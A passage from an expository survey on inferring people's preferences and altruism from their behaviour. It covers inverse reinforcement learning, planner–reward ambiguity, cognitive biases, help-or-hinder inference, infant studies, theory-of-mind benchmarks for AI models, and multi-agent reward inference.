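The remaining step is to show that the true split takes longer to describe than the crude ones. This is a conjecture, supported by arguments but not proved. One argument is that a true account of a person's planner would have to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy would include what each person would pay, but not which part of the price was a mistake.

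One objection to this step is that the true split may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. The laws of physics and the starting positions of the planets are complicated too, but they may be the shortest description of how the planets have moved. If people have goals and ways of pursuing them, the shortest way to write down their policy might use the true split, which would make the crude splits slightly longer. This is a fair reply to the crude splits, but it doesn't address the mirror image.

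The theorems also assume that the planner can be any rule, that behaviour is the only evidence, and that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it can express these manipulations briefly. In a contrived language, the true split could be written as a single character. Choosing the simplest explanation still fails when a program's running time is counted as well as its length, at least for the rote planner. If all the assumptions hold, then whatever a machine meant to help does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible.

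### Assumptions from outside the record

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. People constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

The λ model already assumes that Alice likes money, because it fixes the weight on her own dollar at +1. This rules out an Alice whose preferences are reversed and who always picks the option she likes least. It doesn't rule out a selfish Alice, with a λ of 0, whose planner wrongly counts each of Bob's dollars as 60 cents of her own. She would behave exactly like an Alice with a λ of 0.6. General rules also tend to let some wrong explanations through. For example, requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes explanations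 that put all of the cook's behaviour in one or the other, but it allows a mixture in which she acts by rote in some situations and is rewarded for whatever she does in the others.

The observer can use knowledge of human psychology to narrow the set of planners to ones with familiar failings. The observer might also learn the failings from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the behaviour model and the rewards in separate steps.

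Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help where the decision alone doesn't reveal what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which almost certainly beats his hand, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. The reward functions in these two cases are exact negatives of each other. If an observer could see that she worked out the odds from the cards and called because she expected to win, it would know that she wanted the money. But it would first have to know which part of her thinking was about the cards, which is hard to identify in a computer program and much harder in a brain.

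An observer that only has to predict Alice's next call doesn't need any of this. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares attributing preferences to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. On this account, the purpose of attributing preferences is to find out what people want so that somebody can satisfy it, and an observer can predict people well without finding that out.

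### Unnoticed needs, inability and habit

People's ordinary mistakes can mislead an observer even after it has assumed that they like money and usually pursue what they value. The most important mistake for measuring concern is probably failing to notice that somebody needs help.

Suppose Alice has a λ of 2 and a β of 1 but notices Bob's need only half the time. She gives her $5 almost every time she notices and keeps it when she doesn't, so she gives on about half of all occasions. An observer that assumes she always notices will estimate her λ as 0.5. It would make the same estimate if her λ were 20, because inattention caps her giving at half. Now suppose instead that Alice doesn't care about Bob but gives out of habit on half of all occasions. The observer will again estimate her λ as 0.5.

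| Actor, with a β of 1 | Gives Bob $10 | Gives Bob $20 | Gives Bob $10 after he asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ of 0.5, always notices | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| λ of 2, notices half the time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| λ of 0, gives from habit half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If Bob's gain rises to $20 while each gift still costs Alice $5, her giving won't change whether she is inattentive or acting from habit. The observer can therefore tell that something is wrong with the model, but not which of the two explanations is right. If Bob asks aloud, and asking only draws her attention to him, the inattentive Alice gives every time. A real request also brings social pressure, so a clean test would need another way to make his need obvious.

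*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same idea to simulated driving. Standard IRL assumes that the driver has a complete and accurate picture of the road, so the paper lets it explain the behaviour of drivers with limited attention by adding a reward for driving onto ice. The paper notes that a sensible-looking reward function of this kind may always exist. Similarly, a cook in the kitchen who doesn't notice her colleague running out of onions could seem to enjoy seeing it happen.

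False beliefs lead to similar errors. In an essay on these pitfalls, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer that assumes he knew this will conclude that he wanted a walk. A cook who leaves an onion for a colleague who has gone home could seem to enjoy leaving onions out. Steinhardt and Evans also warn that an observer may be wrong about which actions a person can take. If a cook has a bad shoulder and can't reach the shared counter, she will never pass an onion, and an observer that assumes she can reach it will treat each shift as further evidence of a low λ. With no passes in the record, the best-fitting λ is the lowest one the program allows.

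In the first section's example, a full pot stops a caring cook but not a habitual one. Psychologists use a similar test on animals, in which they let an animal eat its fill and see whether it still works for food. The observer in the kitchen has to look soon after the pot is full, because even a habitual cook will eventually learn that nobody wants the onion.

A model can make any of these errors and still predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. Likewise, if a cook passes 99 onions to earn one large favour, a model in which she enjoys helping will be wrong only once, when she has collected the favour and stops.

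### Ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) tries to infer people's mistakes together with their preferences. A simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. She may wrongly believe that a restaurant is open, and she may give in to temptation. The paper models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at a delay of d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. The observer considers many combinations of her preferences, her beliefs, k, the softmax noise in her choices, and whether she foresees her own temptation, and uses Bayes' theorem to give each combination a probability.

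Hyperbolic discounting can make people abandon their plans, including plans to help. Suppose a cook has a discount rate k of 1 and gives her colleague's welfare a weight λ of 0.8 relative to her own. Helping him costs her 5 and brings him 10 a day later. On Monday she considers helping on Tuesday. The discounted cost is 5/2 = 2.5 and the weighted, discounted benefit is 8/3 = 2.67, so she promises to help. On Tuesday the cost is 5 and the benefit is 8/2 = 4, so she doesn't help. An observer who overlooks hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she lied when she promised.

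The main test of the model used three walks by one person. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and the third ended at a vegetarian café after a longer route that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, since the detour could be explained as a way to avoid temptation. A version that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café. With a margin of 7 points either way, that is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. But it counts against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice as the preferred one. The comparison also uses human opinion as its standard, and people may be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs alternatives.

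Steinhardt and Evans found a larger difference in a simulation of someone who put off a tedious task until the last of nine days. After six days, a model that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned that a high probability. Someone could easily put off a promised visit to a sick friend in the same way.

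### People who are still learning

A new cook may not know whether leaving onions on the counter helps her colleague. Even if she cares about him a great deal, she will give some useless help and miss some chances to help during her first few shifts. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found in simulations that a person who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than one who has finished learning.

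In the simplest example, an actor chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If each fruit is equally likely whatever she does, an actor who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so an observer can't tell from her choices which fruit she likes. But if an actor who is still learning repeats an action after getting an apple and switches after getting a banana, she probably likes apples. Similarly, the new cook may leave an onion more often after her colleague has used one, and less often after the manager has thrown one away. This change shows that she cares what happens to the onion, which an observer might not be able to tell if her policy were fixed.

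Watching someone learn can even reveal differences between reward functions that potential shaping hides. Giles and Chan made four reward functions that all led to the same settled behaviour. Watching a settled actor gave the observer no information about which was the true one, but after watching a fairly consistent learner for 500 episodes, the observer was practically certain of it. This is because a learner responds to rewards as they arrive, and shaping changes when they arrive.

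To benefit from this, the observer has to know that the person is learning. Giles and Chan used a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, each starting with a probability of 4 per cent. When the observer mistook a learner for a settled actor, it gave the true reward function barely more than 4 per cent after 181 episodes. It did just as badly when it mistook a settled actor for a learner. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong mattered much less. For one typical learner, the true reward function still reached at least 20 per cent in most of the settings tested. Giles and Chan add that their results support the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. An observer of third parties can't ask for a rehearsal, but it can give less weight to people's early behaviour. However, the actors were all simulated, and the observer knew what reward each candidate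 function would give at every step.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can learn under two weaker assumptions about the learner. The first is only that her average loss, compared with the best policy, eventually approaches zero. The observer can then find her best action by predicting that she will repeat what she last did in the same situation. But no method is guaranteed to find how much better that action is than the alternatives. If Alice gradually settles on giving Bob $10, the observer learns that her λ is above 0.5 but can't count on learning more about its value.

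The second assumption is that she chooses by softmax with a known β and that her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. Her occasional lapses then indicate how strong her preferences are. The observer can recover the rewards from how often she takes each action if it knows the sum of the rewards, which serves the same purpose as knowing the reward of one anchor action.

### Putting a limit on the mistakes

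The feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues, described in the previous section, needs a limit on how far each actor's choices fall short of the best ones, but it needs no model of how people make mistakes, so the observer doesn't have to choose a β. In a simplified version for one person, suppose Alice gives three times out of four. If her λ is above 0.5, the refusals are mistakes, and her choices fall short by an average of 0.25(10λ − 5). If it is below 0.5, the gifts are mistakes, and the average shortfall is 0.75(5 − 10λ). With a limit of 0.5 per choice, her λ must lie between 0.43 and 0.70, and with a limit of 1 it must lie between 0.37 and 0.90.

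Kim and colleagues prove that when several actors share a reward function, a new actor is certain to narrow the set of possible reward functions if her declared limit is small enough and she spends enough time on situations and actions that nobody has yet shown. None of the actors has to be nearly perfect, as long as their records are varied enough to rule out every badly wrong reward function. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the actors keep a fixed error, while the guaranteed limit on the new method's error can be made as small as one likes.

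The declared limit on how badly people may serve their own ends is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it can't be inferred from their behaviour. It is hardest to set for the mistake that matters most here, failing to notice someone's need. The Alice with a λ of 2 who notices Bob's need half the time loses an average of 7.5 per choice by her own standards. The limit must be at least 7.5 to keep her true λ in the set, but with a limit that high, her behaviour fits every λ from −1 to 2.

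## Telling help from harm by watching two agents

In the examples so far, the observer knew what the recipient stood to gain, which was $10 for Bob and an onion for the colleague. An observer of two strangers usually has to work that out too. If one cook takes the other's pan off the stove while his back is turned, she may have rescued his sauce or ruined it, depending on what he was making. The observer needs some idea of what he wanted before it can tell whether she was helping or harming him.

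In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) modelled how people solve this problem. Their method, inverse planning, is closely related to IRL, but evaluates a short list of possible goals instead of searching for a reward function.

### A reward that contains someone else's reward

The model's world is a small maze containing a flower, a tree and two agents. The Small agent wants to reach either the flower or the tree. The Large agent may want one of these for itself, or it may want to help or hinder Small. If it has one of the two social goals, its reward is

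reward to Large = λ × (expected reward to Small) − (cost of Large's action)

Here λ is the same altruism weight as before, for an actor whose own payoff is only the effort it saves. It is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer.

The formula has no term for pushing or blocking. Large predicts how Small will move, given Small's goal, and picks the actions that raise or lower Small's reward. Depending on the maze, a helper might push Small along, shift a boulder or get out of the way. Effort also matters, since a step subtracts 1 from Large's reward and standing still subtracts 0.1. Suppose a push gets Small to the flower one step sooner, and each step spent there adds 1 to Small's reward. Ignoring the slight discounting, the push adds λ to Large's reward but subtracts 0.9 more than standing still would, so only a helper with a λ above 0.9 gains by pushing.

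Both agents choose their actions by softmax. Small assumes that Large moves at random but favours moves that take less effort, while Large understands how Small plans. Neither agent reasons any further about the other. The next section covers people who adapt to each other.

The observer infers both agents' goals together. For every combination of goals, it calculates how probable the recorded moves are, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable that combination is given the moves. Suppose the flower is on the left and the tree is on the right. Small steps left, and Large then pushes Small further left. In this simplified example, Large is either a helper or a hinderer, all four combinations are equally likely at the start, and the probabilities for the moves are made up.

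| Small wants | Large wants to | Chance of Small's step | Chance of Large's push | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Help | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Flower | Hinder | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree | Help | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Tree | Hinder | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 |

If the observer had seen only the push, the probability that Large is helping would be 0.5, because a helper pushing Small towards the flower and a hinderer pushing it away from the tree make the same move. Seeing Small's own step as well raises the probability to 0.84. Conversely, an observer that already knew Large was a helper would become 99 per cent sure that Small wanted the flower.

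### The step that gives a hinderer away

In one film by Ullman and colleagues, the Large agent moves over first one goal object and then the other. For the first seven frames, Large's goal could be either object or something involving Small. At frame 8, Large steps off the object and blocks Small's path to it.

An agent that wanted the object for itself would have stayed where it was. If the object gives a reward of 1 per step, only to an agent standing on it, then under the experiment's settings an agent that stepped off and came straight back would be worse off by about 2.8 in lost reward and wasted effort. With the consistency parameter β at 2, such an agent would be about 260 times as likely to stand still as to take that step. A helper would have no reason to stand in the way, but a hinderer would. This one step was strong evidence of hindering, both under the model and in the judgment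 of people who watched the film.

### Comparing the model with people

Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, half of which included a boulder that the Large agent could move. They saw each scenario in a full version of 16 frames and in three versions that stopped earlier, which made 96 clips. After each clip, they chose one of four goals for the Large agent (flower, tree, helping or hindering) and rated their confidence.

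Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a model that used ten visual cues, such as how far Large was from each object and whether it was getting closer to Small, but did not infer goals. They fitted this cue-based model to the participants' average answers, which gave it a considerable advantage. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements.

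| Goal of the Large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The overall figures are close because cues work well for objects. An agent that wants the tree goes to the tree. Cues also show that Large has some social goal, probably because it moves away from both objects, and the two models tied at 0.84 on that question. But inverse planning scored 0.73 at telling helping from hindering, while the cue model scored 0.44. In the film of the blocked path, the cue model still couldn't distinguish helping from hindering eight frames after the block.

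The cue model also failed to transfer. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the films without boulders and tested it on the films with them, the correlation dropped to 0.42, and in the other direction it was 0.36. Moving a boulder and pushing someone along look different on screen but have a similar effect on Small's chances. The inverse planning model also had some tuning, because Ullman and colleagues averaged its predictions over a range of settings that fitted the films well, including weights from 1 to 9 on Small's reward.

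People and the inverse planning model sometimes disagreed early in a film. In one case, Small was about to go through a doorway towards the flower when Large came up behind, pushed it one step forward and went off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not, because Small was nearly there anyway and Large could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues mention a related gap in the model. Its helper acts only if Small has some chance of getting a worthwhile reward, but people often help with goals they expect to fail.

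All of these scores measure agreement with human judgement, not whether that judgement was right. The Large agent was a shape in a film, so it had no mind to check the judgements against. The experiment also removed the usual sources of error. Participants knew that both agents could see the whole maze, so they could rule out that an agent blocking the other was trying to help and failing. And Large had either a social goal or a goal of its own, never both, whereas a cook can want her own soup and also care about her colleague's.

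### What onlookers infer from a game show

People, unlike shapes in a maze, have reputations to protect. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied what observers conclude about players of "Split or Steal", the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players talk in front of an audience, usually promise to share, and then secretly choose to split or steal the pot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. A player who wanted only money would always steal, but real players split about half the time.

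In the model, a player cares about money and dislikes ending up ahead or behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's account of guilt and envy. He also has a guess about what the other player will do. Suppose Arthur and Bella are playing for $100, he has guilt g and envy e, and he thinks she will split with probability p. If payoffs count in plain dollars, splitting is worth 50p − 100e(1 − p) to him and stealing is worth p(100 − 100g). He should therefore split when

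g > 0.5 + e(1 − p)/p

If he trusts Bella completely, any guilt above 0.5 is enough for him to split. If he thinks she is as likely to steal as to split and his envy is 0.3, his guilt must be above 0.8. An observer who sees him split should therefore raise its estimate of his guilt and lower its estimate of his envy, but it can't determine either exactly, because he may just trust Bella.

Houlihan and colleagues use a version in which each extra dollar counts for less, and their simulated player also gives some weight to what a reasonable onlooker would infer about him from each choice. So an observer who uses the model in reverse, to infer the player's motives from his choices, has to take into account that the player was thinking about observers.

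The researchers then showed people online a made-up scenario with one player's choice and asked about his motives. Participants thought a player who split was less interested in money, more averse to coming out ahead and less averse to coming out behind than one who stole. They also thought he cared more about looking uninterested in money and unwilling to take advantage of anyone, whereas a player who stole cared more about looking like a strong competitor nobody could exploit. The model's inferences from the same choices were very similar.

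One split raised the estimates of both how much the player minds taking more than his share and how much he wants to look as if he minds. This makes it hard for an observer to measure his concern, though seeing him play an anonymous round would help to separate the two. Houlihan and colleagues say they tested whether the model matched observers, not whether either was correct about the players. They note that people predict others' feelings well in some settings and make systematic mistakes in others.

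### Do infants do this?

Researchers, including Ullman and colleagues, often cite studies of infants as evidence that people infer helping and hindering very early in life. The main source is a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a puppet try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, infants preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer.

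*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* argues that the infants simply liked whichever character they had seen with an eye-catching event, such as the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that tested the bouncing against a social cue, the climber's gaze towards the top of the hill, and concluded that the infants' preference depended on the gaze. An infant needs some sign of where the climber wants to go before a push can count as help, so this result favours the view that the infants were judging help and harm.

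But other laboratories have had difficulty replicating even the basic preference for helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animations that Hamlin's laboratory supplied, and sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions so that she could correct the procedure. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper, compared with 23 of 32 when Hamlin's own laboratory used the same animations. Schlingloff and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 26 studies, which found a preference for helpers overall but larger effects in work by Hamlin and her collaborators than in independent work.

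In a much larger test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants with the hill scene and included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in the analysis. Forty-nine per cent of those who saw a climber preferred the helper, and 56 per cent of those who saw the characters push a lifeless object preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. According to the paper, the preference in this scene is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

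The question is still open for other scenes. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants a puppet that drops a ball, which one rabbit returns and another runs off with. The infants watched at home over a video call, and 22 of 24 looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for about 10 seconds against 6.6. Woo and colleagues chose this scene because earlier studies had found larger effects with it than with another standard scene. They argue that a meta-analysis still shows an overall preference for helpers when it includes the failed replications. Their result is strong for such a small group, but it comes from the laboratory whose effects have tended to be large, and they measured looking, whereas the 37 laboratories measured reaching.

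The preference was also fragile when a rabbit behaved less consistently, as real people usually do. In a second experiment, one rabbit acted out of character on its last turn, after four consistent ones. Twenty-seven of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and only one of the planned analyses found a significant preference. When the odd act came first, the infants showed no sign of a preference.

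Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that infants infer goals as the inverse planning model does. Schlingloff and colleagues mention some findings that suggest they do. In these studies, infants favoured a would-be helper who failed over a would-be hinderer who failed, and they favoured helpers only when the helpers knew what the other character wanted. But these findings rest on the same kinds of choice that have been hard to replicate, so for now the infant studies are weak support for the claim that this inference develops early. Inverse planning as a method for machines doesn't depend on these studies.

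### Tests of language and video models

In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI models can make such inferences about people in a home. They simulated 225 interactions between two people, presented each one partly in video and partly in text, and wrote 900 multiple-choice questions about them. A third of the questions ask whether someone is helping, hindering or acting independently.

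In one example, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a cabinet in the bedroom, where he doesn't find one. Shi and colleagues ask what Jessica was trying to do if she knew what was in the cabinet. The right answer is that she was hindering him. Without that condition, she might have made an honest mistake. They always state enough about a person's beliefs or aims to make one answer clearly the most likely, so their test has an answer key, unlike the maze films.

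Eighteen people answered a sample of the questions and got 94.4 per cent of those on social goals right. The multimodal models of 2024 scored between 33 and 46 per cent, with GPT-4o at 39.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 43.9. Guessing among the three options would give 33. Shi and colleagues found that the models failed mainly because they often couldn't tell deliberate hindering from a failed attempt to help, and because they misread the video when an object was small or hidden by a hand.

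Shi and colleagues' own system, LIMP, scored 67.7 per cent on social goals by adding inverse planning. One model turns the video into a list of actions and words, and a language model then estimates how likely each would be if the person were helping and if she were hindering. LIMP multiplies the estimates for each explanation to get its score. This method suits language models because they are better at writing the lie a hinderer would tell than at recognising a lie. Even with a correct list of actions, GPT-4o scored only 53.2 per cent on the whole test, compared with 76.6 for LIMP.

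Newer models do much better, at least when working from written descriptions. Qian, Liu and Ji (*UserHarness*, 2026) ran a text-only version in May 2026. Their method keeps a separate record of what each person in the story has seen, believes and wants, and rejects answers that don't fit that record.

| Who or what answered | Form of the test | Correct, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 93.5% |
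| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Video and text | 56.4% |
| LIMP | Video and text | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | Text only | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked directly | Text only | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with UserHarness | Text only | 95.9% |
| Hand-written rules, no AI model | Text only | 93.7% |

In the last row, a set of rules with no language model matched the human score, which makes the result in the row above less impressive. Qian and colleagues had refined the rules using the test's questions, though not its answers, and they suggest that some of these benchmarks overestimate how well models understand other minds. The rules alone scored 6.75 per cent on another of their five benchmarks, so the scenes in MuMA-ToM are probably regular enough for a program to exploit their pattern. UserHarness also remained weak on social goals.

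A text-only score also doesn't measure how well a model interprets behaviour it sees. Two studies of more general social reasoning suggest that this is still hard for vision-language models, which take in images and text. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) found that these models matched human judgements less well than a system that builds a model of a rational agent for each scene. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) compared 27 vision-language models with people and found that the models did worse.

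A robot in a real home would also have to work out for itself whether Jessica knew what was in the cabinet. It couldn't tell a lie from an honest mistake unless it had seen her open the cabinet earlier or saw what she did when Kevin came back without the magazine.

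## Separating a person's own goals from concern for others

In the maze films, the Large agent planned around the Small one, while Small treated Large's moves as mostly random. By contrast, two cooks who share a kitchen every day adapt to each other. One leaves onions on the counter because her colleague picks them up, and he checks the counter because she leaves them there. An observer has to explain both habits together because each depends on the other.

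### When everyone adapts

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several actors. In each situation they all choose at once, and the next situation depends on everyone's actions. Each actor has their own reward function, and their best policy depends on what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own policy. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone makes softmax choices given how the others actually behave. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced quantal response equilibrium in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and proved that at least one always exists.

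Suppose two cooks each decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to start a stew or a soup. If both start the stew they get 3 each, if both start the soup they get 1 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. If her colleague starts the stew with probability q, the stew is worth 3q to her and the soup 1 − q. She therefore starts the stew with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(4q − 1)))

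where β is the consistency parameter. The same formula gives his probability from hers, and at an equilibrium both must hold. With a β of 5 there are three solutions, in which each cook starts the stew about 1, 17 or almost 100 per cent of the time. The rewards are identical in all three.

These payoffs come from an example in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024), which states that softmax choice makes the equilibrium unique. That is true of zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) relies on it to infer rewards in zero-sum Markov games, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) to infer rewards and β together. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) extends it to networks of players. Cooks who both want the stew are instead playing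 a potential game. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) explains that in such games a single function tracks what every actor gains by changing policy. Here that function is the shared payoff plus a bonus for randomness, and it has one peak near "both make stew" and another near "both make soup".

An observer could use a rule to pick one equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey show that as errors shrink to zero, softmax choice singles out one Nash equilibrium in almost every game, and *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* identifies which one in two-person coordination games. For the cooks, the rule starts from random choices and raises β gradually, which leads to the stew. A pair who had settled on soup would also be in equilibrium, but the rule would wrongly predict stew for them.

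A good fit to one of these equilibria is also weak evidence that people choose this way. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that any behaviour in any one-shot game fits some quantal response equilibrium if the observer can choose how errors are distributed. The data can count against the model only if the observer makes an assumption about errors, such as softmax.

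### What an equilibrium reveals

Suppose both cooks always make stew. This shows only that each prefers stew to soup when the other makes stew. Freihaut and Ramponi list other reward functions that fit equally well. In one, stew is best whatever the other cook does. In another, what matters most is that they don't both make soup. So the observer can't predict what one cook would do if the other changed dishes. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest keeping only the reward functions that fit every equilibrium of the original game, but they acknowledge that computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

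Softmax cooks reveal more because they sometimes do the other thing. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one actor has a β of 0.5 and picks the equivalent of stew 78 per cent of the time, while the other has a β of 1 and picks it 89 per cent of the time. Let x be how much better stew is than soup when the colleague makes stew, and y how much better soup is when the colleague makes soup. Dividing the logarithm of each actor's odds by β gives

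0.89x − 0.11y = 2.53
0.78x − 0.22y = 2.09

so x is about 3 and y about 1, which are the true values. This works only because the observer knows both values of β and assumes that the two actors have the same payoffs.

Even then, x and y compare only her own options, stew and soup, for a given choice by her colleague. We can't tell from them whether she is glad when he makes stew. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that, in general, a softmax actor's behaviour reveals only her reward for each of her own actions, averaged over what the others do, and even this average has the usual single-actor ambiguity. If she and her colleague have five actions each, her reward function has 25 entries per situation, but her policy supplies only four independent numbers.

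The data requirements also grow quickly. The number of observations in Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee rises with the number of combinations of actions, which is 25 for two cooks with five actions each and 3,125 for five cooks. It also rises with 1/p⁴, where p is the probability of the rarest action, so halving p multiplies the requirement by 16. The guarantee gives an upper limit, and a real observer might need far fewer observations.

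One approach is to assume that the reward separates into a part that depends on the actor's own action and a part that depends on the other person's. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in zero-sum games this assumption is enough to identify the parts up to a constant. A reward with an altruism weight can also have this form.

### Own rewards and altruism in one group

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that in a group of n people, person i's total reward is

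Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' own rewards)

where rᵢ is her own reward, which depends on the situation s and her own action aᵢ, and λᵢ is her altruism weight. Dividing by n − 1 means that λ multiplies the others' average own reward, so a λ of 1 gives that average the same weight as her own. If everyone has a λ of −1, the total rewards add up to zero and the game is zero-sum. If everyone has a λ of n − 1, they all have the same total reward and the group acts as a team.

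In this model, Alice's concern for Bob affects her behaviour only through the situation he will face after she acts, which she can change to help or harm him. She can't change what he is doing at the moment she chooses, so the reward he is about to get doesn't influence her choice.

Suppose Alice can put an onion in her own pot, which is worth 0.6 to her, or pass it to Bob by leaving it on the counter. Bob will use it one step later and get an own reward of 1. If Alice gets an own reward of w from passing, for instance because she enjoys a tidy handover, and γ is 0.9, then passing is worth w + 0.9λ to her. With a β of 10, she passes 95 per cent of the time if w + 0.9λ is 0.9. That is true if w is 0 and λ is 1, if w is 0.9 and λ is 0, and for every mixture in between, so watching her with Bob for longer will not show which combination is correct.

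On other shifts she works with Carol, who cooks without onions and leaves them where they are. Passing onions to Carol helps nobody, so it is worth only w.

| Alice's own reward for passing | λ | Passes to Bob | Passes to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | under 1% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 95% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

In this example the observer already knew what an onion was worth to Bob, but usually it doesn't. Alice's behaviour depends on λ and Bob's reward only through their product, so a λ of 0.5 and an onion worth 2 to Bob would lead to the same behaviour as a λ of 1 and an onion worth 1. The observer therefore has to learn Bob's own rewards from his behaviour, which also reflects his concern for Alice.

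### Seeing each person in two groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem is that observing each person in two sufficiently different groups determines every λ exactly and every own reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. For example, three cooks can form three pairs, with each cook in two of them. For larger groups, adding one person to the pool can be enough, again with as few as three groups.

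Villin and Dimitrakakis define "sufficiently different" precisely using a rank condition, which they adapt from the test that Rolland and colleagues devised for one actor in two environments. Alice's partners take the place of the environment. If she leaves an onion on the counter, it is gone a moment later when Bob is there but remains when Carol is there. The rank condition compares what Alice's actions lead to with each set of partners. It holds if the only change to her own rewards that could go undetected in both groups is adding the same constant to every reward.

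In the proof, the observer's estimate of Alice's λ is wrong by some amount δ. This error adds δ times her partners' average own reward to her total reward in each situation. Her predicted behaviour could stay the same if a second error cancelled this addition, which might happen in three places.

Under the rank condition, the observer's estimate of how much Alice values future situations can be wrong only by a constant. The rewards to others vary between situations, so this error cannot be mistaken for concern for her partners.

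An inference method could misjudge Alice's own rewards. Those rewards are the same whether she works with Bob or Carol, so one correction would have to cancel the error with both partners, although they do well in different situations.

The observer could also misjudge the rewards of Alice's partners. To compensate for an estimate of λ that is twice the true value, it would have to halve its estimates of all Bob's rewards. But the observer also sees Bob's choices, with Alice and with others, and the halved estimates would not fit them. If none of these corrections works, δ must be zero.

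The argument assumes that the partners' rewards vary across situations, but the theorem doesn't list this as a condition. If nothing that happened changed Bob's or Carol's rewards, Alice's concern for them would add the same constant to her reward in every situation. It would never affect what she did, so her λ couldn't be inferred no matter how many groups she was observed in.

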